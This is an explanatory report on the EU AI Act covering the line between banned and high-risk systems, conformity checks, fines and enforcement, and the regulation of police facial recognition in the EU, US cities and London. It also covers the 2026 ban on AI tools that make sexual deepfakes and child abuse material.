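In section 2.6 of its guidelines, on the border between Articles 5 and 6, the European Commission says that using a high-risk system may in some cases amount to a prohibited practice. For example, a system that decides who receives welfare benefits is normally high-risk, but it is illegal if it meets the conditions for social scoring. Conversely, most systems that fall under an exception to a ban will be high-risk.

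A company that successfully relies on an exception to a prohibition must still manage risks, check its data, document the system and make sure that people can oversee it. The Commission hopes that this work will also keep permitted systems from gradually becoming prohibited ones. For example, a lender that has to document where its data come from is more likely to notice if some of them are unrelated to credit.

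Under Article 6, a system is exempt from the high-risk category if its provider shows that it performs only a narrow procedural task, but the bans in Article 5 still apply to it.

Neither the ban nor the high-risk entry for emotion recognition covers fatigue monitors, because they don't infer emotions. Software that analyses the mood of employees' emails is also outside both provisions, though it could still be high-risk as a tool for monitoring staff.

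The postponement leaves a larger gap because, under the European Union's 2026 amendments, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin will have to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private lender could therefore use a credit-scoring system from 2026 indefinitely without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as nobody significantly redesigned it. The bans apply to older systems too.

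### Who checks a high-risk system

For most uses in Annex III, the provider checks its own system against the Act's requirements, without an outside body. This applies to seven of the eight areas, including employment, credit and law enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page.

Biometric systems are the exception. A provider of emotion recognition or another high-risk biometric system may assess it without outside review only if it has fully applied official technical standards. If no such standards exist, or the provider has followed only part of one, it must use a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out assessments. Because the standards are delayed, more biometric systems need outside checks, while providers of credit-scoring systems assess themselves with less guidance.

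| System | Who checks before sale |
|---|---|
| Software that reads customers' emotions | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied official standards |
| Credit scoring or ranking of job applicants | The provider |
| AI in a medical device or other regulated product | Whoever the law on that product requires |
| Biometric system for police, immigration or asylum authorities, where an outside check applies | A public market surveillance authority |

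The Act lets the Commission extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The mention of capacity suggests lawmakers worried about a shortage of qualified assessors.

A notified body may not be a strict examiner, because the provider usually chooses and pays it. In the research on other industries that Guha and colleagues reviewed, this arrangement made auditors less accurate. The 2026 amendments change it slightly for some large companies. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, the Commission will generally be responsible for any outside assessment and will delegate the work to a notified body. The company will still pay for the assessment but will no longer choose the assessor.

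The Act has no general licence for AI systems. A provider of a hiring program can start selling it after completing its own assessment and the paperwork, without waiting for permission. An authority may examine the system later and order changes or a withdrawal. An assessment by a notified body is closer to a licence, since a product that needs one can't lawfully go on sale without it. The closest thing to an official permit is the prior authorisation police need for live facial recognition.

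A substantial change requires a new assessment, so systems that keep learning after release could need one constantly. The Act therefore doesn't count changes as substantial if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment. American regulators are exploring a similar solution for medical devices. This approach works only if the provider can predict how its system will change.

### Fines and the enforcement record

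A company that engages in a banned practice faces a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, including those of the high-risk requirements, the maximum is 15 million euros or 3 percent, according to *The EU AI Act* (2024), a guide by the law firm Orrick. A company with a turnover of 10 billion euros could be fined up to 700 million euros for a banned emotion-recognition system and up to 300 million for a credit-scoring system that breaches the high-risk requirements.

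The difference is greater for some smaller companies. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, firms just above the size limit for small and medium-sized businesses pay at most the lower of the two figures for a high-risk breach, but this relief does not cover banned practices. Such a firm with a turnover of 100 million euros faces a maximum fine of 3 million euros for a high-risk breach and 35 million for a banned practice.

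Public bodies may face much smaller fines. Each member state decides whether its own authorities can be fined and by how much, and EU institutions that break a ban can be fined at most 1.5 million euros. Many of the Commission's examples of illegal social scoring involve tax offices, welfare agencies and city governments, so the largest fines may not apply to some of the most likely offenders.

Anyone who has grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a national market surveillance authority, which can also investigate on its own initiative. If a case crosses borders, the Commission can decide whether the system is illegal, so that countries don't reach different answers.

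About a year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement or other regulatory action under Article 5, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum think tank. This could mean that companies had stopped using the banned systems, or that few had used them in the first place. It's at least as likely that the enforcers weren't ready. The bans took effect six months before authorities gained the power to enforce them in August 2025, and some countries took longer to decide who those authorities would be.

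Ireland's draft law, published only in February 2026, proposed splitting enforcement of the bans among several existing bodies. The Workplace Relations Commission would handle emotion recognition at work, the central bank would cover financial services, and the media and data protection regulators would share other parts. Each body knows its own sector, but a person with a complaint may struggle to find the right one.

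The Future of Privacy Forum notes that authorities had already used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, to act against some of the practices the AI Act prohibits. An authority with an established law and past decisions to rely on has little reason to test a new prohibition first.

### Do the tiers measure risk?

The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Some legal scholars argue that its categories don't follow from this definition, and that the line between banned and high-risk systems is mainly a political compromise. Lawmakers set no criterion for when a risk becomes unacceptable, and the Commission acknowledged when it proposed the law that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. Parliament and national governments then added to both lists during the negotiations with little explanation.

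These critics also dislike the fixed list in Annex III. It can cover a harmless tool, such as one that finds duplicate files, because someone uses it in a sensitive field, and the provider then has to justify an exemption. But a health app that isn't legally a medical device may fall outside the high-risk tier even if it gives patients dangerous advice.

Critics also say the Act pays too little attention to benefits. EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer argue that a device's benefits outweigh its risks. Suppose an AI system diagnoses a disease more accurately than its rivals, but nobody can explain how it reaches its answers. It's unclear whether the AI Act lets the manufacturer argue that the system's accuracy justifies accepting its opacity.

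The lack of evidence is a fair criticism, but a fixed list lets a small company look up its product and find out reasonably quickly which rules apply, an advantage that critics underrate. If regulators had to assess each system individually, companies would wait longer and regulators would need data that often don't exist. Article 6 exempts some harmless tools, but the exemption involves paperwork.

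The Commission can also add high-risk uses to the list or remove them, and must consider a use's benefits when it adds or modifies one. Under Article 6, it can change the conditions for exemption where there is "concrete and reliable evidence". The critics accept that these powers could fix much of the problem, but it is unclear whether the Commission will gather the evidence.

A deeper objection is that an action either violates someone's fundamental rights or doesn't, so it makes little sense to grade violations from minor to serious and manage them like product defects. This argument counts mostly against the high-risk tier, and it arguably supports Article 5, where lawmakers banned certain practices because they considered them wrong in themselves. Yet even the ban on social scoring depends on whether treatment is proportionate, which is a question of degree.

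### Are the bans too narrow?

The opposite criticism is that Article 5 prohibits too little. A ban applies only if all its conditions are met, so a company can avoid it by showing that one is not. The European Commission also says authorities should interpret the bans narrowly, because violations interfere most with other people's freedom and carry the highest fines.

A bank might use cameras to guess from customers' emotions whether one of them is about to commit a robbery. The Commission says the ban on emotion recognition doesn't cover this if the bank has sufficient safeguards and doesn't track its employees. But if the software misreads emotions, security guards may confront an innocent customer. Customers have less to lose than employees whose boss is watching, and they can go to another bank if they know the system is there. The Act requires deployers to tell people when emotion recognition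 is operating, with some exceptions for law enforcement.

The Commission's main answer is that other rules cover what the bans leave out. These include the high-risk tier, once its duties apply, and laws on privacy, discrimination and consumer protection. A practice that Article 5 does not ban can still be illegal under any of them.

Earlier cases give some support for this. In 2020 a Dutch court ruled that SyRI, a government system for assessing fraud risk, was unlawful. Poland abandoned a system that profiled unemployed people after it was found unconstitutional. Neither case required Article 5, but both concerned systems that governments had already put into use, whereas the Act lets an authority intervene when a provider first offers a system for sale.

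The Act lets member states go beyond its bans to protect workers by keeping or adopting stricter rules on employers' use of AI. The Commission says, for example, that a member state could ban emotion recognition at work even for medical purposes.

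## Police facial recognition: a ban with exceptions that works like a permit

Police use facial recognition in two main ways. In a live search, cameras scan everyone who walks past, and software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police want to find. In a retrospective search, officers take a face from a photograph or recording and look for it in a database. The EU AI Act bans most live searches by police in public places and treats retrospective searches as high-risk. San Francisco forbids its police to run either kind of search, while British police run both.

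The EU's ban on live searches is in Article 5(1)(h). About 40 of the 135 pages of the European Commission's guidelines cover this ban, more than any other prohibition, and much of that text explains when police may still run such searches.

### The three exceptions

The ban covers "real-time" biometric identification at a distance in publicly accessible places for law enforcement. "Real-time" includes short delays, so police can't avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes before running the search. The ban doesn't cover a shop that scans customers for known shoplifters on its own behalf, but the shop's system is high-risk and privacy law applies.

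Police may run a live search only if it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- finding particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or finding missing people
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- locating or identifying a suspect in a serious crime on a fixed list, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the maximum sentence is at least four years in prison

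Police looking for a pickpocket can't use any of these.

### What police must do for each search

A search that fits an exception is still illegal until the police have met the conditions in paragraphs 2 to 7 of Article 5.

The first condition is a national law. Each member state decides whether to allow live searches, and it may adopt only some of the exceptions or set stricter limits. In a country without such a law, the ban has no exceptions.

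The police force must then assess how the system would affect fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. It may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person it is looking for, and it must limit the search by time, place and person.

Next, the force sends a reasoned request to a court or an independent administrative authority, whose decision is binding. The court or authority may approve the search only if it is satisfied, from objective evidence or clear indications, that the search is necessary and proportionate. In an urgent case, police may start first and request authorisation within 24 hours. If authorisation is refused, they must stop immediately and delete all the data and results. Police may also delay the registration in an urgent case, but they must still carry out the rights assessment.

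Police may not take any decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone, such as an arrest, solely because the software reported a match. They must also notify the national market surveillance and data protection authorities of each use. Those authorities report to the Commission every year, and the Commission publishes totals.

These rules work much like a licence, except that the court approves one operation, whereas a licence for a medical device approves a product. A judge who authorises a search is unlikely to know whether the software makes more mistakes with some ethnic groups than with others. The Act addresses that problem mainly through the rules for its high-risk tier.

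### A missing child at a station

Suppose a nine-year-old disappears on a school trip and a witness thinks she entered a large railway station. The police want to connect the station's cameras to facial recognition software.

The police first check whether national law allows live searches for missing people. If it does, and the force has already assessed and registered the system, an officer can prepare the request quickly. The request would contain the child's photograph, the witness's account, the name of the station and a time limit of perhaps six hours. It should also explain why staff watching the ordinary camera feeds would probably miss her in the crowd.

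A child alone in a station is in obvious danger, so the police could start the search immediately and ask for authorisation afterwards. The watchlist would contain only the child's face, but the software would still scan every traveller, which is why the Act requires a court to consider the effects on everyone, not just the child.

If the software reports a match, an officer goes to the platform and checks. Suppose the girl is with a man the police don't know. The match gives them no authority to arrest him, though what the officer sees and hears might. If they suspect him of kidnapping and he leaves with her, they could request a live search for him under the third exception.

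The court authorised a search for one child, so the officers can't also add the faces of 50 wanted burglars to the watchlist, even though the cameras are already running.

### Searches of recorded footage

The police might also want to search that morning's recordings to see which train the girl took. The Act doesn't ban this, but it classes the software as high-risk.

Under Article 26(10), police who search recordings for a particular suspect or convicted person need authorisation from a court or an administrative authority, beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need it to first identify a possible suspect from verifiable facts linked to the crime, such as a picture of someone breaking a window. They also don't need it to search for the missing girl. The Act rules out untargeted searches that have no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person. These rules, like the other duties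 for sensitive high-risk uses, don't apply until December 2027.

The case for treating recordings more leniently is that police can't use them to follow someone through a city in real time. That difference matters less to people who attend a demonstration, because police may be able to identify them from recordings a week later. People who expect this may stay at home, just as they would if the search were live.

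### Bans in American cities

In 2019, San Francisco became the first US city to ban its own departments from using facial recognition. Berkeley, Boston and Cambridge, Massachusetts, followed. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a freedom of expression organisation, studied these bans as examples for campaigners and found that they differ widely in scope. Some forbid officials from using results that another body obtained, accepting the software as a gift or giving a third party a permit for it. Others mainly restrict what the city itself buys or uses.

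Many of the bans have exemptions, which vary by city and cover criminal investigations, missing people, software that blurs faces and information that officials receive by accident. An exemption for criminal investigations allows the use that the ban's supporters usually fear most. ARTICLE 19 argues that the effect of such an exemption depends on who decides when it applies, how much discretion they have and what safeguards follow. The EU Act specifies all three in some detail.

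Even a strict ban can cause practical problems. San Francisco had to amend its ordinance within months because it had outlawed city-owned phones that unlock by recognising the user's face.

Police have also found ways around the bans. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked other agencies to run at least five face searches since 2019, none of which produced a match. A police spokesman said the requests had violated the ordinance, but the department faced no consequences from the city. In Austin, Texas, which also had a ban, officers received results from at least 13 searches by a neighbouring force.

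New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in 2020 and partly lifted the ban in 2022. In 2025 The Washington Post reported that a private camera network had been sending live facial recognition alerts to the city's officers, although the rules still prohibited such surveillance. A ban on city departments' use of facial recognition has little effect when a private group runs the software, unless the ban also stops officers from using the results.

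San Francisco's police department has had few known violations for its size over several years, so the ban probably reduced use a great deal. But nobody can count informal requests that left no record, and officers have little reason to stop when the city imposes no penalty.

### Regulated use in Britain

Britain has no statute specifically for police facial recognition. Forces rely on general police powers, human rights and data protection law, and their own policies. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police in *Bridges*, partly because the force's rules did not make clear who could be on a watchlist or where officers could use the cameras.

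London's Metropolitan Police adopted a more detailed policy in September 2024. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, and Shaun Thompson, a community worker, challenged it in court. The software had matched Thompson to his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped Thompson near London Bridge and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints.

The claimants lost in the High Court in April 2026, according to the court's summary of *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). The police policy allows live searches in three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect events and critical infrastructure, and where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. The judges found that these limits, together with rules on watchlists and approval by senior officers, prevent arbitrary decisions.

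The claimants had not argued that the policy was disproportionate, so the court did not decide whether catching wanted people justifies scanning everyone else. Page (2026) also notes in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered.

| | EU AI Act | London's policy | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live searches by police | Banned, with three exceptions | Allowed in three situations | Banned |
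| Who approves a search | A court or independent authority | Senior police officers | Nobody can |
| Whom police may look for | Specific people who fit an exception | Anyone on a watchlist of about 18,000 | Nobody |
| Searches of recordings | High-risk, but allowed | Outside this policy, but allowed | Banned |

The Metropolitan Police publishes a log of its live facial recognition searches, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). Its entries for 6 January to 16 October total 295 deployments and about 4.6 million faces, with people counted again each time they passed. The software produced roughly 2,900 alerts, of which police confirmed 17 as false. About 1,500 alerts, just over half, led to an arrest.

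Officers logged 280 of these deployments as being at crime hotspots and 15 as being at events, such as football matches and the Notting Hill Carnival. They logged none as a search for missing people at a hotspot or as a response to intelligence about where someone would be. The EU's exceptions are designed for searches with a specific target. Most of London's deployments would probably be illegal in the EU, because police there can't set up cameras on a busy street to look for thousands of people wanted for all kinds of offences.

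The British government plans a law of its own. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, it promised independent tests for bias, a statutory code of practice and a new watchdog. The law would require police use to be proportionate and based on intelligence. In extreme cases, the watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force that broke the rules from using the technology. In the EU, by contrast, a court must normally approve each search beforehand.

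The plan lacks many details. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed it in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) but asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, who would decide whether a technology is acceptable and whether the watchdog would have enough money. He had also seen differences in practice between police forces. As of 17 November, the government had yet to introduce the bill in Parliament.

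### Do safeguards make the practice normal?

The philosopher Evan Selinger and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog argue that no set of safeguards is adequate. In *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression* (2018), they point out that people can't easily hide or change their faces, and that governments already have cameras and large collections of photographs. Adding facial recognition to these is cheap. The technology removes what they call obscurity, the protection people have in public because strangers can't easily find out who they are.

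Selinger and Hartzog oppose regulation partly because they predict that police will first get permission to use facial recognition to find terrorists and missing children, then expand its use. Police will buy equipment, train officers and point to successes, while the public gets used to being scanned. Each extension will look small compared with what police already do, and the rules will make it look legitimate. Selinger and Hartzog conclude that lawmakers must ban the technology before people and institutions come to depend on it. ARTICLE 19 similarly warns that permissive regulation can encourage and legitimise its use.

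Events in Britain fit much of the prediction. London police made 962 arrests after live facial recognition searches in the year to September 2025 (Metropolitan Police, *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*, 2025), and about 1,500 in the first nine and a half months of 2026. In May they used the technology at a protest for the first time (Statewatch, *England*, 2026). The government is paying for 40 more camera vans, bringing the total it has funded to 50. By November, 100 London officers were testing handheld devices (Big Brother Watch, 2026).

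But this growth happened without a dedicated law, so we can't infer much from it about what strict safeguards would do. It may be better evidence that police expand their use of facial recognition when nobody outside the force has to approve it.

The police reply that the technology catches dangerous people. Mark Rowley, the head of the Metropolitan Police, argues in Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) that policing will fail if officers aren't allowed to use technology to keep pace with criminals. The Home Office cites a trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, that led to 173 arrests in about six months, including those of people wanted for rape and kidnapping. Crime in the area fell by 10.5 percent from the year before.

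Some of the people arrested would have been caught anyway, and the figures don't show how many. The fall in crime is weaker evidence than the arrests because the government gives no comparison with similar areas that had no cameras. At Notting Hill, police stopped 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. Supporters can call this useful monitoring, while critics can point out that the other 79 were stopped and not arrested for a breach.

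Results also depend heavily on location. Railway police spent £320,000 on a trial at London stations and scanned more than 500,000 faces, according to *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026). The software produced one false match and did not lead directly to any arrests.

Accuracy is the strongest part of the police case. Seventeen false alerts in 4.6 million faces is about one in 270,000. It is more troubling that eight of the ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 involved black people, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Yet even if half the people scanned had been black, chance would produce at least eight in ten only about one time in 18. The software may not be the only cause. People are most easily mistaken for someone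 who looks like them, so the make-up of the watchlist also matters.

Better software could remove this problem, but Selinger and Hartzog object even to a system that never makes a mistake. ARTICLE 19 reports that some campaigners therefore warn against relying on error rates alone, though inaccuracy remains an important argument. A perfectly accurate camera at a protest would identify every wanted person in the crowd, but it might also keep away some people who have nothing to hide.

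Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* advises Britain not to copy the EU's safeguards, which it considers vague at best and easy to circumvent at worst. The EU's annual reports should eventually help test that criticism, because they must include how many requests courts decided and the results. If courts approve almost every request and the number of requests rises each year, the case for a ban without exceptions will be much stronger.

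## Sexual deepfakes: a ban that contains a duty to take safeguards

In July 2026 the EU added two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act, which have applied since 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that make realistic sexual images, videos or audio of identifiable people without their consent. The other covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. An image generator's legality depends on whether its provider has done enough to prevent misuse. No court or authority approves the generator in advance, whereas police can lawfully run a live facial recognition search if a court approves it.

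### How the bans came about

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill to simplify the AI Act and delay parts of it. The Commission did not propose these bans. In late December, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, gained picture-editing features. People then used it to create sexualised deepfakes of women and girls and share them directly on the social network X, according to *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that 23,000 Grok images appeared to show children, according to the news site AI CERTs.

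Regulators opened investigations into X almost immediately, using the GDPR and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires online platforms to deal with illegal content and other risks. These laws apply to the platform that spreads a picture and to the personal data in it, but no EU law specifically prohibited the software that made the picture. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who co-led its work on the bill, told Euronews (2026) that there had been "a big lack of legal certainty until now".

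The omnibus bill, already going through Parliament, gave campaigners a quick way to change Article 5. Child Helpline International's *EU Agrees to Ban AI Nudifying Tools and AI-Generated CSAM* calls it a "key opportunity" for child protection groups, which had been asking for a worldwide ban on "nudifiers", apps that undress people in photographs. The law firm Slaughter and May's *AI Omnibus Update* reports that Parliament included a ban in its position on the bill. Governments were also considering a ban, and in comments published by the Council of the EU (2026), Ireland asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences.

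Negotiators reached a deal in May, and Parliament approved it in June, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The law entered into force on 27 July and gave companies until 2 December to make their systems comply.

### What counts as prohibited material

The ban on non-consensual material covers realistic depictions of someone's intimate parts or of someone engaged in sexually explicit activity. The person must be identifiable, and their consent must be explicit and specific to the generation or manipulation of the material. The European Union's legislators explained the limits in recital 12, part of the law's preamble, which guides courts but doesn't bind them like the articles do. These examples follow that explanation:

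| What the system makes | Does the ban cover it? |
|---|---|
| A realistic nude picture of a colleague without consent | Yes |
| The same picture with the colleague's explicit consent | No |
| A realistic nude picture of a politician standing on the moon, without consent | Yes, because only the person has to look real |
| An obvious cartoon of the politician naked | No |
| A realistic picture of a colleague in a bikini without consent | No, if it shows no intimate parts or sexual activity |
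| A nude picture of an invented adult | No |
| A brighter version of an existing nude photograph | No |
| A more revealing version of that photograph, without consent | Yes |

The bikini example shows that the ban covers only some of the "sexualised" pictures at issue in the outcry over Grok. A picture can be sexual and humiliating without showing any of the body parts listed in recital 12. Legislators kept the ban narrow partly to protect freedom of expression.

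The ban on child sexual abuse material applies regardless of consent. A system may produce such material where national law recognises a right to do so, such as for a criminal investigation. The European Union's legislators also intended this exception to cover people who test whether a system complies with the ban. Without it, a developer could break the law by checking whether its filters work. The ban on material showing adults has no similar exception, but a tester can use photographs of people who have consented.

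### The intent test and the safeguards test

A provider may not put a system on the market if its intended purpose is to make either kind of material. Texas also bans systems intended to make such material. The EU added a second test for systems that providers designed for something else. The official wording, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), prohibits releasing such a system if all of the following are true:

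- The system's design, training or features make the prohibited material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
- People can get that outcome without significantly modifying the system.
- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent the outcome reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

A ban based only on intent would probably have missed Grok, because xAI offered it as a general assistant. It would also be easy to evade, since the maker of a nudifier could rename it a virtual fitting room and tell customers not to misuse it. But a ban on every system capable of making these pictures would have outlawed much ordinary image software. A model that can draw realistic bodies and edit photographs of real people can usually combine the two unless its developer prevents it. Recital 12 therefore leaves providers free to develop the capability.

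The safeguards test amounts to a duty to manage risk. A provider has to predict how people will abuse its product, choose measures to prevent it and respond when those measures fail. The Act requires much the same of providers of high-risk systems, but under the new bans poor risk management can make the product itself illegal and expose the provider to the higher fines for banned practices.

Whether a deployer breaks the ban depends only on its purpose in using the system. An advertising agency that uses a poorly filtered image generator to make pictures of furniture doesn't break the ban if the software accidentally produces a nude. But if an employee bypasses a generator's strong safeguards to make a nude image of a real client, the agency may have broken the ban even though the provider did nothing wrong.

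The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for purely personal purposes. A man who makes a nude picture of a neighbour at home, presumably a common kind of misuse, is therefore probably outside the ban. The European Union's legislators made clear that the new bans don't prevent prosecution where criminal law forbids making such pictures. The company that supplied the app can still be liable under the AI Act.

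### A purpose-built nudifier

Suppose a company advertises an app that removes the clothes from people in any photograph. An authority can establish the app's purpose from its advertisements and instructions, without testing the software or asking about filters.

The company might reply that it serves only adults who want such pictures of themselves. The ban allows this, but under recital 12 the company must distribute the app in a way that lets it reliably collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. A box for the customer to tick would hardly be enough, because the customer may be lying. The company might have to contact the person in the photograph and check their identity. So even under the intent test, whether the app is legal can depend on a safeguard, though no such safeguard would make an app for child sexual abuse material legal.

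### A general image model with filters

A more difficult case is a popular online image editor whose provider has trained the model to refuse sexual requests and scans each picture before showing it. Suppose users try to make prohibited pictures 10,000 times a day and the safeguards stop 99.9 percent of the attempts. The editor would still produce ten such pictures a day, or about 3,650 a year.

Whether this breaks the ban depends partly on which words an authority emphasises. The binding text requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material. Recital 12 is more lenient. Under it, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood, though the recital gives no acceptable failure rate.

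How the safeguards failed also matters. If the ten pictures come from ten different tricks and the provider closes each gap quickly, the outcome is hard to reproduce and the provider is correcting misuse. If all ten come from one phrase that has circulated on a forum for a month, the provider will have trouble arguing that its safeguards are adequate.

Before legislators settled the text, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, argued that a provider with appropriate safeguards should not be liable when someone jailbreaks its system. The final law is somewhat stricter. Under recital 12, providers have to take account of foreseeable ways around their safeguards, such as rewording a request, unless they involve significant technical modification.

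Stuart Russell and colleagues would consider even this too weak, because they want developers to show before release that a system will not cross a red line on essentially all inputs. Their standard would probably have removed most image generators from the EU market. Under the EU's test, a system that sometimes produces prohibited pictures can remain legal if nobody knows how to do much better.

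### An openly released model

Some developers publish their models as files that anyone can download and run. The developer can't watch for misuse, suspend an abusive customer or fix copies already on other people's computers. Of the safeguards listed in recital 12, cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse are still possible, because their effects are built into the file. Filters that run alongside the model are much weaker, because a user may be able to switch them off.

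The Act's general exemption for free and open-source systems doesn't cover prohibited practices. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, warned during the negotiations that a badly drafted ban could affect the legality of open-source general-purpose models, though it still wanted a longer list of prohibitions (BEUC, 2026). Legislators responded by making corrective measures depend on what is reasonable for the system, given factors such as how its provider released it. For an open model, this might mean publishing a corrected version and warning people about the old one.

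Whether the developer is responsible for what a modified model produces will depend largely on what counts as a "significant technical modification". Deleting one line of code that calls a filter probably doesn't count, so the developer would remain responsible, but retraining the model on thousands of pornographic images probably does. Once someone has published the result of that retraining as a small add-on file, others can install it in minutes, and the law doesn't make clear whether installing it is also a significant modification.

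The person who publishes a complete system retrained for this purpose becomes the provider of a nudifier. AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* asked for this division of responsibility, which makes people who deliberately remove safeguards liable. This division is fair to the original developer, but if the publisher is anonymous, the authority has nobody to fine.

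It is also unclear whether the ban covers the bare model file. The ban applies to AI "systems", which the Act distinguishes from models. A model usually needs other components, such as a user interface, to become a system. But Recital 12 mentions open-source releases, so legislators evidently meant to cover at least some of them.

### Who judges whether safeguards are adequate?

Providers first judge for themselves whether their safeguards are good enough. A general image generator isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so it doesn't need a conformity assessment, and a cautious provider can't get a certificate that its filters are adequate. The provider also doesn't have to prepare the technical file required for a high-risk system, so an authority that questions its safeguards may have to reconstruct what it knew and did.

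After release, which authority judges a system's safeguards depends on who built it. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms. Grok falls under the AI Office on both grounds. National authorities supervise small nudifiers built on somebody else's model. In practice, the Commission will apply the safeguards test to the largest companies, while national officials pursue most makers of nudifiers.

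For a very large platform, the AI Office is supposed to start from the risk assessments and independent audits that the DSA already requires. An audit under the DSA may therefore help the AI Office decide whether a company has crossed a red line in the AI Act. However, officials may use information obtained under one of these laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. A company with damaging audit results has little reason to agree, and the AI Office would then have to use its own powers to investigate.

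People can also complain to the authorities or go straight to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Judges in different countries may disagree about which safeguards are adequate until the EU's Court of Justice settles the question. The Commission published draft guidelines on the day the bans took effect and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027, so providers currently have to comply without final guidance.

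The advantage of vague wording is that a standard tied to the state of the art rises as filters improve. If the law listed particular filters, providers could install them and stop there, even after users had learned to defeat them. But the companies with the best filters effectively set the standard, and a small developer may not be able to afford filters that good. Legislators tried to allow for this by requiring only measures that are "reasonable for the specific AI system".

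### A ban in 2026 and high-risk duties later

The law that created these bans also postponed most of the Act's high-risk duties, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The reasons given in recital 40 are that standards, guidance and national authorities were all late, and that keeping the original date would have greatly increased costs.

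The postponement angered civil-society groups. A joint analysis by nine organisations, published by the digital rights network EDRi as *The AI Omnibus* (2026), called the law a "rollback of AI safeguards before they even apply". AlgorithmWatch's summary, *The AI Omnibus*, accepted that sexual deepfakes do severe harm but objected that legislators had put the bans into a bill presented as technical simplification, although the Act has its own procedure for reviewing prohibited practices. The groups also complained that emotion recognition used on migrants remained legal. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* urged Parliament and governments to reject the whole package, arguing that the deal showed lobbyists they could reopen any duty they disliked.

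Parliament's negotiators had defended the deal when they reached it in May. Arba Kokalari, who led Parliament's work alongside McNamara, said the changes make the rules more workable and that Europe needs to make it easier to build AI. McNamara said the bans give authorities "the tools to act" against systems that violate people's dignity. Both comments are in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, which reproduces Parliament's announcement of the deal.

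The objection to the procedure is fair, but a separate review would probably have taken longer while people went on using the apps. More seriously, the reasons for delaying the high-risk duties also apply to the safeguards test. In December 2026 providers of image generators had no official standard and no final guidelines, and many countries had no authority ready to supervise them. The intent test doesn't have this problem, because nobody needs a technical standard to recognise an app that advertises undressing people. Legislators could have started with the intent test and added the safeguards test a year later, although that would have left general-purpose tools like Grok outside the ban for that year.

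A related duty also took effect on 2 December. Providers of generative AI that was on the market before August must now mark its output as AI-generated in a form that software can read. These marks could help investigators trace a deepfake to the system that made it, but they don't prevent anyone from making one.

### Enforcement since 2 December

National authorities were poorly prepared. While legislators were still working on the ban, only eight member states had designated a market surveillance authority, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*. A regulator in Luxembourg said it had the skills to enforce the AI Act but no legal power until the national parliament passed a law. Italy and Denmark were among the few countries that had already passed one.

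On the first day, the European Commission used the DSA rather than the AI Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudifiers off their services. App stores are often the main way people find these apps. AI CERTs reports that a review in January counted 55 nudifiers on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store.

A day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge a law, but the sites' operators had known the date for months, and the prospect of the ban had evidently not made them leave.

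The fines may not deter them much either. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) points out that the maximum fine for a banned practice is 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower, for small and medium-sized firms. A nudifier company with a turnover of one million euros therefore faces a fine of at most 70,000 euros, which might be less than its annual profit. An order to withdraw the app would hurt the company more, if the authority can find it and enforce the order.

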